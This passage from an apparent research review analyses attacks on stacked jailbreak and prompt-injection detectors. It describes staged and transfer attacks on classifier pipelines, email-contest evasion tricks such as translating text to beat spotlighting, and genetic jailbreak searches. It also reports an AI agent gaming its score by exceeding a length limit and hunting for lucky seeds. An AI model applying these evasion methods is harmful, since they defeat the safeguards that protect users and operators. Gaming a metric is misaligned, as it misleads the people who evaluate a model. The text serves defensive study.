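An attacker can sometimes beat several detectors by working on each one separately instead of all at once. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) did this in *STACK*, against a pipeline meant to stop jailbreaks. One classifier screened the user's request, the chat model Qwen3-14B answered it, and another classifier screened the answer. Both classifiers were copies of Gemma 2 prompted with examples. The researchers set the thresholds so that the pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests, which is stricter than most operators could accept.

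They tested the pipeline on requests for help with weapons that could cause mass harm. An existing attack, which rephrases each request up to 40 times using persuasion techniques, never succeeded. The staged attack succeeded on 71% of the requests. It starts from a rephrased request that the chat model will answer, then finds text that makes the input classifier accept that request, and finally targets the output classifier through the model's answers.

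This attack assumes that the attacker can submit requests to the whole pipeline and can tell which stage blocked each one. Suppose an attack needs two parts, and one in 100 candidates works for each part. An attacker who sees only whether the whole attack succeeded has to get both parts right at once, which takes about 10,000 random attempts on average. An attacker who can also see when the first classifier accepts a request can find a working first part before searching for the second, which takes about 200.

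The attacker could see only whether a classifier had accepted the text, not its score. McKenzie and colleagues therefore scored each candidate by the share of 16 prompts that the classifier rejected. The training took 507 hours on H100 processors and cost about $1,000, not counting the cost of finding good settings. They combined the parts in four ways, and the best combination gave 71%.

The parts of the attack also interfered with each other. When McKenzie and colleagues removed the classifiers, the staged attack did worse on the chat model than the rephrased requests alone, because the added text made the model's answers less helpful or relevant. The pipeline therefore gave some protection even after the attacker beat its classifiers. A later version of the attack could reduce this loss by including the interference in its objective.

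McKenzie and colleagues also tested a version of the attack that relied on transfer. They built a substitute pipeline with Qwen3-based classifiers and simpler instructions, developed the attack there using the classifiers' scores, and then used it on the original pipeline. It succeeded on 33% of requests after only 15 hours of training. They still gave the attacker some help by checking texts against the original classifiers one at a time to choose which to use. They write that an attacker could choose them by trying combinations on the whole pipeline instead, but that would take more queries.

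McKenzie and colleagues recommend hiding which stage blocked a request. They suggest making all refusals look alike, for example by having the chat model write them even when a classifier made the decision. They also suggest running every stage even after an early one flags the input, because a quick refusal reveals that the first classifier blocked it. This gives up the computation a cascade saves by stopping early. When they wrote, Claude Opus 4's interface showed which component had blocked a query, and an attacker could work it out for GPT-5.

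Hiding the stage doesn't prevent transfer. To prevent it, they advise developers not to release their classifiers or close relatives, even through a moderation service, and to make them differ from public models by training on private data or starting from an unreleased model. They also think their transfer attack would fail against an output classifier that reads the answer while the model is still writing it. These are recommendations, not results, and developers who stack freely downloadable detectors can't keep those detectors secret.

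Nate may never learn what happened to his email, so unless he can set up the same assistant himself and practise on it, he is closer to an attacker who relies on transfer.

### AI agents that design the search

People designed all of these attack methods, whereas *Claudini* (2026) uses AI agents to design new ones. An agent such as Claude Opus 4.6 receives the code for more than 30 published attack methods, their results, and a script that scores new methods under a fixed compute budget. It then repeatedly proposes a method, writes the code, runs it and reads the result. The agent improves the algorithm that produces attack texts rather than writing the texts itself.

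One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and *Claudini* reports their success on 40 others. The best published method got 48% past the classifier, and the best methods from two separate runs of the agent got 75% and 80%.

The other target was the 70-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign, the same hardened model that Nasr and colleagues had attacked. The agents developed their methods by trying to make smaller, unrelated models output random strings. These methods then succeeded on all 50 prompt injections against SecAlign, while the best published method succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning. The injections only had to make the model print one word, which is easier than making an agent use a tool.

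The agents mostly combined published ideas and tuned their settings. Claude's best loss on one test was 0.12 with the library of earlier methods and 2.12 without it. Late in one run, Claude also began to game the score by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and searching for lucky random seeds, which didn't help on new requests. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack had similarly learned to repeat a phrase many times because this raised the score. A tester who automates attacks therefore has to check that high-scoring texts work.

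*Claudini* treats its results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. It tested the agents against one model at a time, and the methods they produced need the target's weights. An attacker facing several open detectors could replace the scoring script with a joint objective and keep the rest of the process, although the gradients would be harder to combine if the detectors split text into different tokens. Against a closed detector, the agent would have to work from the detector's verdicts, as in Ma and colleagues' experiment, or rely on attacks that transfer from other models.

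## What happened when whole stacks were attacked?

Two studies tested attacks on complete stacks instead of single detectors. In the first, people wrote emails to get past all the defences around an email assistant, and the stack was clearly harder to beat than any single defence in it. In the second, a program searched for jailbreaks that would get past seven safeguards around a small chat model. Most of these safeguards did nothing against the program, and stacking them helped little.

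### The email contest

The first study is LLMail-Inject, the contest in which Nate's email succeeded. In its main phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, 292 teams sent 370,724 emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues offered 40 versions of the task, one for each combination of four levels, two assistant models (Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini) and five defences. The defences were Microsoft's text classifier Prompt Shield, the TaskTracker probe, a language-model judge, spotlighting, and a stack of all four. Spotlighting replaces the spaces in an email with a marker and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text, so it isn't a detector.

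When a team attacked the stack, the feedback didn't show which detector had caught an email, but the team could find out by sending the same email to the versions with a single defence. The staged attack by McKenzie and colleagues also depended on being able to attack each member separately.

Abdelnabi's team designed level 4 to be the hardest. The user asks about the second-quarter budget, and the assistant retrieves the ten most relevant emails. The attacker's email has to be one of them, and it has to make the assistant find a profit forecast in another email and send it to the attacker. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini:

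| Defence | Share of teams that succeeded, among those that tried |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% |
| TaskTracker | 44% |
| Language-model judge | 32% |
| All four together | 17% |

The stack was beaten by 17% of teams, about half the share that beat the judge, its strongest member. Because a skilled team tends to beat every defense, multiplying the four separate rates gives too low an estimate, about 4%. Teams also chose which versions to attempt, so if mostly the stronger teams tried the stack, its protection is better than it looks from the 17%.

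Attackers of GPT-4o-mini did worst at level 1, where the assistant read only two emails, even though level 4 was designed to be the hardest.

Teams that eventually beat a defence first failed an average of 89 times against the classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the judge. The counts varied widely. For the judge, the standard deviation was 948, so at least one team must have failed more than 2,000 times. The averages also exclude teams that gave up and don't account for what a team had learned on other versions of the task. Abdelnabi and colleagues don't report this average for the stack.

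A person would need a long time to write five hundred emails, but a program can do it quickly. One winning team had a language model reword an email that already worked, and about one in 10 to 15 of the new versions succeeded.

### How the winners did it

A team called Abyss Watchers described how it built emails to beat the whole stack. It first added invented email exchanges until the text was long and coherent enough to pass the judge. For TaskTracker, it appended a made-up conversation reporting progress on the user's summary. Because spotlighting puts its markers where the spaces are, the team then translated the text into Japanese or Chinese, which don't put spaces between words. The result usually passed the text classifier without further changes.

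Two other winning teams also reported that the emails that got past the judge usually got past the classifier and TaskTracker, but that they needed a different approach to beat spotlighting. If that was typical, much of the drop from 32% to 17% may have come from spotlighting, the only defense in the stack that isn't a detector.

The contest data also suggest that evading detection weakens an attack. The organisers recorded what the assistant did with every email, including those the detectors had flagged:

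| | Undetected emails | Detected emails |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant used the email tool | 4.0% | 18.6% |
| Address and content also correct | 1.7% | 11.7% |

If the detectors had been switched off, the emails they caught would have succeeded about seven times as often as the ones they missed. But this comparison exaggerates how much evading detection weakens an attack. Contestants sometimes sent harmless emails to see how a detector reacted, and these count as undetected attacks that failed. Every failed email in the versions with only spotlighting also counts as one, because those versions had no detector. Almost no attacks succeeded against spotlighting when Phi-3 had more than two emails to read, perhaps because the markers confused the model.

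Still, at least one team noticed the same trade-off. RainaResearch, a winner in the contest's second phase, wrote that its complex attacks evaded detection better but worked less often.

### The second phase

For the second phase, in March and April 2025, the organisers strengthened almost all the defences. They updated Prompt Shield, ran TaskTracker on newer models, and had a language model rewrite the judge's instructions after reading attacks that had fooled the judge. They warned the assistant about instructions in emails and removed the special markers that many winners had used to fake a new user turn. They also added a blocklist of sentences from earlier successful attacks. To catch rewordings, they had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each sentence, then set that sentence's threshold based on how far the paraphrases strayed from the original.

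This time, 110 new teams sent 90,916 emails, and none beat the full stack around GPT-4o-mini. That was the best result for any stack in the contest, but Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the changes, since every version of the task had the new warnings and the blocklist. Under its new instructions, the judge also had to flag an email "when in doubt", which probably blocked more attacks but also caused more false alarms.

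A zero also means less when few teams can beat even one member. A snapshot of the leaderboard for level 1 shows these numbers of successful teams:

| Defence | Phi-3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 23 | 6 |
| TaskTracker (three versions) | 13 to 19 | 3 to 5 |
| Language-model judge | 6 | 3 |
| Full stack | 3 | 0 |

If each of the three teams that beat the judge around GPT-4o-mini had a 50% chance of beating the stack, all three would still fail one time in eight. The evidence is somewhat stronger because no team succeeded at level 2. But three teams got past the same defences around Phi-3, so part of the protection came from GPT-4o-mini itself.

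The contest also tested only one goal, sending an email, and the attackers were people competing for prizes over a few weeks. RainaResearch joined with six days left. An attacker with more time or a more valuable target might have kept going.

### Which attacks did the members miss together?

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran each detector on the 25,323 different emails from the main phase that had made an assistant use its email tool. They did the same with combinations of detectors under flag-if-any. Because all the detectors saw the same emails, their failure correlations follow from the joint-miss formula:

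| Pair | Missed by each | Missed by both | Expected if independent | Failure correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 39.6% and 23.9% | 11.0% | 9.5% | 0.07 |
| Text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 39.6% and 11.9% | 7.6% | 4.7% | 0.18 |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 and on Phi-4 | 23.9% and 11.9% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 0.32 |

The classifier and TaskTracker failed almost independently when TaskTracker ran on Phi-3. Two versions of the same probe shared more failures, but together they missed fewer attacks than either did when paired with the classifier. The classifier's lower accuracy outweighed the benefit of its more independent failures.

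Using judges from different companies may not make their failures much less correlated. Yang compared GPT-5.5 with a DeepSeek model in tests on agents' actions, without an adaptive attacker. The correlation was 0.50 when a judge's request for human review counted as a miss, and 0.27 when it counted as a catch. Both figures are within the range he found for other pairs of judges.

The contest's judge did much better than the other detectors. Alone, it caught 99.4% of the 25,323 emails and missed about 150. Adding the classifier and both probes raised the share caught to 99.8%, with about 50 missed. Those three detectors together missed only 4.4% of all the attacks, but they missed roughly a third of the ones that got past the judge. This fits the winners' reports that an email good enough to pass the judge usually passed the other detectors too.

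The judge caught 99.4% of attacks in the replay, yet 32% of teams beat it. Most of the replayed emails came from teams working against some other defence, so the 99.4% is weak evidence of how well the judge catches attacks aimed at it. A team also needs only one success, and at a miss rate of 0.6%, someone who sends 500 different attacks can expect three to get past the judge. Attackers also improved, and the judge missed 3.5% of the attacks from the second phase.

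The larger set also raised more false alarms. The organisers ran the detectors on 1,000 real emails from the archive of the energy company Enron. The classifier flagged none of them, the judge 5.0%, TaskTracker 4.0% on Phi-3 and 5.7% on Phi-4, and all of them together 10.0%. The organisers consider 10% too high for a real deployment. Adding the classifier to the judge would have cut the share of missed attacks from 0.6% to 0.4% without adding any false alarms in this sample. Adding both TaskTracker probes as well would have cut it to 0.2% but doubled the false positive rate. The organisers may have used slightly different thresholds for the two tests, so this trade-off is approximate.

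### Seven safeguards against jailbreaks

The second study concerns jailbreaks. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B and tried to make the model comply with 100 harmful requests. Two filters check the prompt, one for improbable text and one for unusual token patterns. Two probes monitor an early layer and a middle layer. An 8-billion-parameter guard model classifies both the prompt and the answer. A refusal-priming prompt makes Vicuna more likely to refuse. An aggregator has Vicuna respond to several altered copies of the prompt and returns a refusal or an answer, whichever is more common.

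The main attack was a genetic search that wrapped the request in framing sentences from a fixed pool and favoured combinations that made Vicuna more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The search could only return a prompt that the safeguard let through, but it could use blocked prompts to build new ones. A weaker attack had a language model read Vicuna's replies and use them to rewrite the prompt. This attack tried a median of 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search.

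They ran both attacks against each safeguard separately, three times with different random seeds. They also measured how many of 100 harmless requests each safeguard refused:

| Safeguard | Unmodified harmful requests blocked | Attack success, genetic search | Attack success, rewriting | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Improbable-text filter | 0% | 72% | 24% | 8% |
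| Token-pattern filter | 0% | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 21% | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | – | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Aggregator | – | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 98% | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 unmodified requests but none of the prompts from the genetic search. The improbable-text filter stopped every prompt with a gibberish suffix but none of the readable prompts from the search. Only the guard model helped much against the search, though the aggregator helped a little.

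### Three meanings of failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people confuse three quantities when discussing whether safeguards fail together. The first is whether two safeguards are vulnerable on the same harmful requests when an attacker attacks each one separately. The second is whether they fail on the same prompt. The third is how often an attacker beats the full stack.

To measure whether the safeguards failed on the same requests, they listed the requests on which the genetic search had beaten each safeguard and compared the lists. Among pairs that exclude the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Correlations this high don't by themselves show that the safeguards share weaknesses. Even if neither safeguard in a pair did anything, the two lists would resemble each other, because the search would tend to succeed on the easy requests and fail on the hard ones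 both times.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked Vicuna repeatedly with no safeguard at all. The results of separate runs correlated at 0.62 on average. The highest correlation for any pair of safeguards exceeded this by only 0.03, less than the variation between runs. The difficulty of each request accounted for 71% of the correlation between safeguards by one method and 83% by another. The safeguards weren't independent, but the correlations provided no evidence that their mechanisms shared a weakness.

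To test whether the safeguards failed on the same prompts, they collected the 800 prompts that the search produced in one round of attacks on the seven safeguards and the unprotected model, then ran every safeguard on all of them. The improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe blocked none, so Vicuna gave the same answers with either of them as with no safeguard, and their correlation was exactly 1. The token-pattern filter blocked 7 prompts, the middle-layer probe 30, and the guard model 786.

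With the guard model excluded, prompts succeeded 72% of the time against the safeguard they were built for and 70% against the others. These safeguards rarely blocked anything during the search, so the high transfer rate doesn't show that the attacks exploited a common flaw.

### Attacking the assembled stack

To test the assembled stack, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the genetic search against all seven safeguards at once, against six without the guard model, and against four pairs. They compared the results with a prediction, the share of requests on which the search had beaten every member separately:

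| Stack | Attack success | Predicted | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Both filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-pattern filter and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

None of the pairs did better than its stronger member. But no pair contained two safeguards that worked against this attack, so this doesn't show that a second effective detector is useless. The six-member stack beat its best member by about seven percentage points, less than half the predicted improvement. With the guard model included, the attack succeeded too rarely to show whether the other six members added anything.

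In all five stacks without the guard model, the attack succeeded more often than predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but luck in the search may explain much of it. If they had run the search twice on Vicuna with no safeguards, each run would succeed on 74% of requests. With a correlation of 0.62 between runs, both would succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 67%. That is seven points below 74%, even though there are no safeguards to interact, and the gaps for the four pairs were seven to nine points. An unlucky run against one member removes a request from the prediction even if the attacker could have succeeded on another try, and this has more chances to happen with six members.

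Whatever causes the error, an operator who tests each member of a stack separately and counts only the attacks that beat all of them will tend to think the stack is safer than it is.

### A weaker attack beats the strongest member

The guard model cut the genetic search's success rate from 74% to 3%, but the rewriting attack succeeded against it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search's budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the search leaves the request recognisable inside its framing sentences, while the rewriting model turns it into something the guard model classifies as harmless.

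They add that the guard model isn't useless, because 81% of rewriting attempts still failed against it. But 78% failed with no safeguard, so the guard model lowered this attack's success rate by only about three points.

The refusal-priming prompt was the best defense against the rewriting attack, cutting its success rate from 22% to 7%, though it did nothing against the genetic search. Combining the two defenses is therefore reasonable, since an operator doesn't know which attack will come. The stack's 2% was measured only against the genetic search, so it doesn't show how well the pair would resist rewriting. A rewriting attack with a larger budget might also defeat the priming prompt.

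### What the stack did to harmless requests

The full stack refused 83% of harmless requests, while the guard model alone refused 26%. The full stack's attack success rate was 2% instead of 3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards still refused 82% of harmless requests but let 57% of attacks succeed.

On a separate set of 400 harmless requests from a benchmark for excessive refusals, the full stack refused 99.5%, the guard model 35% and Vicuna with no safeguards 16%. Those requests resembled harmful ones, so a stack would refuse less of an ordinary user's traffic.

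Other combinations reduced usefulness much less. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 19 jailbreak attacks and 15 defences, and found that well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss of usefulness. Luo and Han had first discarded the defences and combinations that most damaged a model's answers, while Alotaibi and Ahmed kept all seven of theirs. Luo and Han also measured usefulness on ordinary instructions, which would trigger fewer unnecessary refusals than requests chosen to resemble harmful ones. Their attacks came from earlier research and had fixed query budgets, so the results are weaker evidence about an attacker who designs an attack for a particular combination.

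### A second target model

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily. The genetic search succeeded on 15% of requests without safeguards and on none of 300 attempts against the full stack. But the full stack also refused every harmless request, half of which Llama 2 had refused even without safeguards.

Without the guard model, the search succeeded 6.3% of the time against the other six safeguards combined. This was again no better than the best single safeguard, the refusal-priming prompt, which the search beat 5.3% of the time, and worse than the predicted 1.3%.

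Attacks through the aggregator succeeded 50% of the time on Llama 2, far more often than with no safeguard. Most of the increase came from stronger prompts. To get past the aggregator, the search had to find prompts that still worked after random alterations, and these were also more effective against the bare model. The same prompts succeeded 53% of the time with the aggregator and 42% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Having to get past a defense may therefore lead an attacker to find a stronger attack.

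Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat both date from 2023 and are tiny compared with current commercial models. A newer model might refuse many of the prompts that succeeded against Vicuna, leaving fewer attacks for the safeguards to stop. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that their results don't establish anything about frontier models or prompt injection. Their automatic grader agreed with a human 79% of the time on a sample of answers that it had judged the same way five times. Errors of that size can't explain the difference between 74% and 3%, but they could explain a difference of a few points between two stacks.

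### Why the email stack gained more

The studies differ most clearly in how strong the stacks' members were. Each of the contest's four defences stopped at least 40% of the teams that tried to beat it at level 4, so an email built to beat one of them still had to get past others that worked. In the jailbreak stack, five of the seven members made no measurable difference to the genetic search, so it met little further resistance once it had got past the guard model.

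The attackers also got different feedback. The genetic search used the probability that Vicuna would begin its answer by agreeing, while the contestants got only yes-or-no answers. The numbers of attempts were fairly similar. Teams that beat the judge failed about 500 times first, and the search tried a median of 720 prompts per request. Better feedback may therefore have helped the search more than its larger budget did. Nasr and colleagues' automated search, which used confidence scores, usually beat single injection detectors within a few dozen queries. Abdelnabi and colleagues didn't run a search like that against their stack, and it might well beat the teams' 17% success rate.

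It's less clear how much the difference between injections and jailbreaks matters. The contest was harder for the attacker because an email had to make the assistant use a tool correctly as well as evade the detectors, while Vicuna would answer most harmful requests once the search had found suitable framing. But injections are also harder to detect, because they needn't contain anything harmful. The contest's stack did well despite this, at least against people who had to guess why their emails had failed.

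## Can a stack be designed to resist adaptive attackers?

The email stack and the jailbreak stack differed mostly in how strong their individual detectors were, so someone designing a stack might start by looking for the strongest single detector. Several recent detectors have withstood adaptive attacks, but the detectors' own developers ran nearly all of those attacks.

### Detectors reported to survive adaptive attacks

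In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prompt an off-the-shelf language model to find injected text in whatever an agent is about to read, and delete that text before the agent sees it. With GPT-4.1 as the checker, attack success on the AgentDojo benchmark fell from 54.5% to zero, with a false positive rate of 0.56%. To test adaptive attacks, they ran AgentVigil against the defended agent. AgentVigil mutates attack templates and keeps the ones that succeed most often. Its five best templates succeeded in 0.34% of cases.

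Those templates weren't very good attacks, though. With PromptArmor switched off, they succeeded in 37% of cases, while templates that AgentVigil had developed against the undefended agent reached 70%. The search probably had too few successes to guide it. Nasr and colleagues' attack on DataSentinel also failed almost completely at first, and succeeded only because they kept running it. Shi and colleagues left out attacks that use gradients, reasoning that most agents run on closed models.

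In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) attacked PromptArmor and seven other defences with a language model that rewrites failed injections, and they concluded that current defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. PromptArmor also misses fixed attacks. In *PIShield*'s comparison of detectors, it missed 46% of injections on average, and between 12% and 93% depending on the dataset. The miss rate depends heavily on the model that does the checking. In Shi and colleagues' own tests, GPT-3.5 missed 16% of injections and GPT-4.1 missed 0.13%.

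PIShield found that optimising an injection made it easier for its linear probe to detect. The attacker had the weights of both the model and the probe, and ran 100 steps of GCG on 100 examples from each of four datasets. The probe missed at most 2% of the optimised injections, about as few as before the attack. But 100 steps is a fifth of GCG's standard budget, and the paper doesn't report how far the attack lowered the probe's score or how many of the optimised injections still worked. Without those figures, the low miss rates could be due to a failed optimisation rather than a robust probe.

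*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on a model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. The classifier sorts outside text into three classes: text whose instructions conflict with the user's task, text whose instructions support it, and text with no instructions. This should prevent false alarms on, for example, a grammar tool's advice to simplify a sentence. The paper's adaptive attack used 50 steps of GCG and raised the miss rate from zero to between 5% and 8% on three models. It also reduced the injections' success rate against an undefended model from 41–49% to 17–20%.

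Jia and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between evading the detector and hijacking the model, but the attack may just have been weak. Their printed loss includes the term −0.1·log p, where p is the probability that the detector assigns to the "conflicting" class. Minimising that term raises p, which helps the detector. The sign may be a misprint, but even with it corrected, the attack would have given evasion a small weight and stopped early. The optimised injections also got worse at hijacking the model, even though the rest of the loss rewarded hijacking, so the optimiser may have worked poorly.

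Nasr and colleagues complain that designers who test against optimised attacks usually use a generic one, such as GCG, without adapting it to the defence. The PIShield and AlignSentinel papers did better by adding their detectors to the attacker's objective. Still, nobody outside the two teams seems to have published an adaptive attack on either detector, so a designer shouldn't yet rely on either one alone.

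### Members that use different methods on the same text

If no single detector is reliable, the next option is to combine detectors that an attacker can't fool in the same way. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tests an open-source engine with 34 detectors. They include keyword rules, a fine-tuned semantic classifier, a check for sudden changes in writing style, and a method borrowed from DNA matching that compares text with known attacks while allowing for synonyms.

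The style check doesn't run on texts shorter than 100 tokens. Munirathinam shortened 20 attacks that the check had caught to below that length, and it then caught none of them. The whole engine still blocked all 20, and it blocked 14 with the semantic classifier switched off. This was a fairly easy test for the engine, because the attacks had been adapted to one detector and still contained blunt commands to override instructions. In a separate test, the synonym-matching detector went from catching 19 of 20 attacks to catching none once the attacks used synonyms missing from its published list. Nobody has yet tried to evade all the engine's detectors at once.

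Munirathinam also hid 30 injections in business documents and worded them like the surrounding prose. With the semantic classifier off, the engine caught 22 of them and flagged 2 of 20 clean documents. It caught all 18 injections meant to steal data, change the assistant's role or misuse a tool, but only one of the six meant to extract the system prompt. On its own, the style check caught none of the 30 and flagged two clean documents, so an operator with documents like these would do better without it.

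Using judges built on different language models brings small gains at best. Le and colleagues combined five judges by averaging their scores, and fitted the weights and the threshold to part of their data. They measured performance with F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real:

| Number of judges | Best F1 | Combinations that beat their best smaller subset |
|---|---|---|
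| 1 | 0.880 | – |
| 2 | 0.896 | 4 of 10 |
| 3 | 0.901 | 2 of 10 |
| 4 | 0.899 | 0 of 5 |

In principle, adding a judge should do little harm, because the fitting procedure can give it a weight close to zero. The losses on held-out prompts therefore probably come from overfitting, as the dataset contained only 159 attacks. Those attacks were also fixed in advance, so the gains are weak evidence of how the combination would perform against an attacker who targets it.

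The same caution applies to larger gains from combining different kinds of defence. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that attack success fell from 73.2% to 41.0% with a content filter, to 23.4% with prompts that mark the boundary between instructions and data, and to 8.7% with the complete set of defences. Most of the attacks that still succeeded were in the benchmark's most sophisticated category, and an adaptive attacker would send only those.

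### Members that read activations or actions

Detectors can also use different inputs. A probe uses the model's activations, so an attacker has to control how the text affects the model as well as how the text looks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's jailbreak filters, found that the errors of a probe and a separate text classifier were more independent than those of two text classifiers. An attacker who has the model's weights can still add the probe's score to the attack objective, as in the joint attacks described earlier. An attacker without the weights can't compute the activations and has to learn from refusals.

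A third kind of detector reads the action that the agent is about to take. Nate can phrase his email however he likes, but if he wants a message sent to a certain address, that address has to appear in the agent's call to the email tool. *SkillHarm* (2026) tested guards of this kind against attacks hidden in "skills", files of instructions that an agent loads to learn a task. Before each step, a language model read the user's task, the skill files and everything the agent had done so far, then allowed or blocked the next action. The results for two kinds of attack were:

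| Guard | Successful attacks missed | Other runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4% and 12% | 42% and 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36% and 44% | 26% and 14% |

Some of the other runs may have contained a failed attack, in which case blocking them wasn't a mistake. Even so, few operators could accept a guard that stops two runs in five. The attacker's text also reaches this guard through the skill files, where the attacker can write a justification for the action.

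He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, argue that most defences fail because they look for signs of injection in text that the attacker controls. They tested several defences on a small Qwen model. The most successful fixed attack against each defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. One reworded injection contained no command and instead reported that a team meeting had highlighted the need to forward an earnings report to an outside auditor.

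Their alternative, RETA, trains the agent to reason about whether its next tool call follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't change. During training, another model writes injections and earns rewards both for succeeding and for finding new strategies. After training, none of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates on two models were 2.9% and 3.8%. The result is promising, but the designers ran the attacks themselves. The model doing the reasoning also reads the injection, so an attacker can try to get it to treat the injected action as part of the user's task, especially if the user's request is open-ended.

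### Anthropic's production classifiers

Anthropic has put more effort than most into testing a stack it also deploys. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), protects a chat model against jailbreaks with two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other scores the model's answer as it is written and can stop the answer partway. To train both classifiers, Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content (the "constitution") and had language models generate training examples from it.

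An input classifier and an output classifier make each other harder to evade. A jailbreaker might get past the output classifier by asking for the answer in code, but that request also has to get past the input classifier.

In about 3,000 hours of attacks on an early version of Anthropic's classifiers, no participant found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. Anthropic then retrained the classifiers to refuse less. The later version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks therefore tested the stricter early version, not the one with the low false positive rate.

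The 2026 successor replaces the separate output check with classifiers that evaluate the answer together with the conversation before it, which makes it harder to split a harmful exchange into parts that each look innocent. It also runs as a cascade, in which a larger classifier checks only what a lightweight one has flagged. An attacker then has to fool only the lightweight classifier, but Anthropic can set it to flag a great deal because a false alarm at that stage only uses some extra computation.

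Probes suit the first stage because the model has already computed the activations they need. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compared systems that each refused 0.1% of a public set of real conversations. The best probe was nearly as robust as a separate classifier, and the two combined were more robust than either alone. The complete system uses about a fortieth as much compute as a single large classifier of the new type and refuses 0.05% of production traffic. It also held up well in 1,700 hours of attacks. But outside attackers have found jailbreaks that get past deployed versions of these classifiers.

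It isn't clear how much of this success would carry over to prompt injection. A constitution can describe forbidden content in advance, but nobody can write a similar list for injections, because whether an action such as forwarding a report is harmful depends on whether the user asked for it. Anthropic also keeps its classifiers' weights private, while Meta and Protect AI publish theirs.

### Random or secret members

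An operator can make an attack harder to prepare by choosing a detector at random for each input. Let αᵢ be the probability of choosing member i, and let mᵢ(x) be 1 if that member misses the text x and 0 if it catches it. Then:

probability that x passes = α₁m₁(x) + … + αₙmₙ(x)

Running every detector under flag-if-any catches at least as many attacks as running one chosen at random. But choosing at random takes less compute and raises fewer false alarms, because if each detector flags 1% of benign inputs, a random choice among them still flags only 1%.

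If a stack picks one detector at random for each message, and every effective injection triggers at least one detector, an attacker can't be sure that any single message will get through. But the attacker can improve the odds by resending it. With three equally likely detectors, an email that passes two of them gets through two-thirds of the time, and at least one of three copies gets through 96% of the time. Random selection doesn't protect against an email that passes all three.

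In research on images, Pinot and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization Matters* that, under certain assumptions about the attacker, a random mixture of classifiers can be more robust than any fixed classifier. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, then found that the usual test of such mixtures was misleading because it followed the average of the members' gradients, which can cancel out even when a change that fools several members exists. Their attack worked through the members one at a time and kept a step only if it increased the expected error. Against this attack, the random ensembles were less robust than single networks with adversarial training.

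An attacker who can only submit text and observe the verdict has to deal with noisy verdicts. The attacker needs about 200 submissions of each wording to tell one that passes 60% of the time from one that passes 50%. That is a real obstacle if submissions are limited, but a small one for a program that can run freely.

Keeping the membership of a stack secret denies the attacker a private copy to practise on, but the secret is hard to keep if the members are public detectors. Suppose an attacker suspects ten of them. For each one, they can look for a text that it flags and the other nine pass, and then submit the ten texts. Under flag-if-any, each verdict shows whether the corresponding detector is in the stack. Private detectors take longer to expose, but the attacker can still use every verdict as a labelled example to train a copy, as Yao and colleagues did. Changing the members regularly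 forces the attacker to start again, unless the attack already passes every likely member.

A random key that the operator redraws for every check, as in known-answer detection, can't leak in this way, but an attacker may not need the key. In one attack found by Lipeng He and colleagues, the injection tells the model to complete its normal security routine, including the tokens, and then carry out the attacker's request.

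### Less feedback and fewer attempts

Operators can also slow the attacker's search by hiding why an attempt failed. In the rewriting attack by Geng and colleagues, the attacking model makes the next version subtler if a defence detects the injection, and more forceful if the agent reads the injection but ignores it. If the operator makes these two outcomes look alike, much as McKenzie and colleagues advise, the attacker doesn't know which change to make.

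A detector that blocks most fixed attacks may add little protection against an attacker who gets good feedback. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested a detector for web pages that blocked 94.5% of the original injections. An adaptive attacker then had up to 64 attempts per page. Each attempt started with the browsing agent in the same state, and a critic model analysed the agent's behaviour to explain each failure. The attacker succeeded on 93.6% of pages without the detector and on 84.2% with it. Someone who plants text on a real website wouldn't normally see the agent's behaviour, and couldn't reset the victim's browser.

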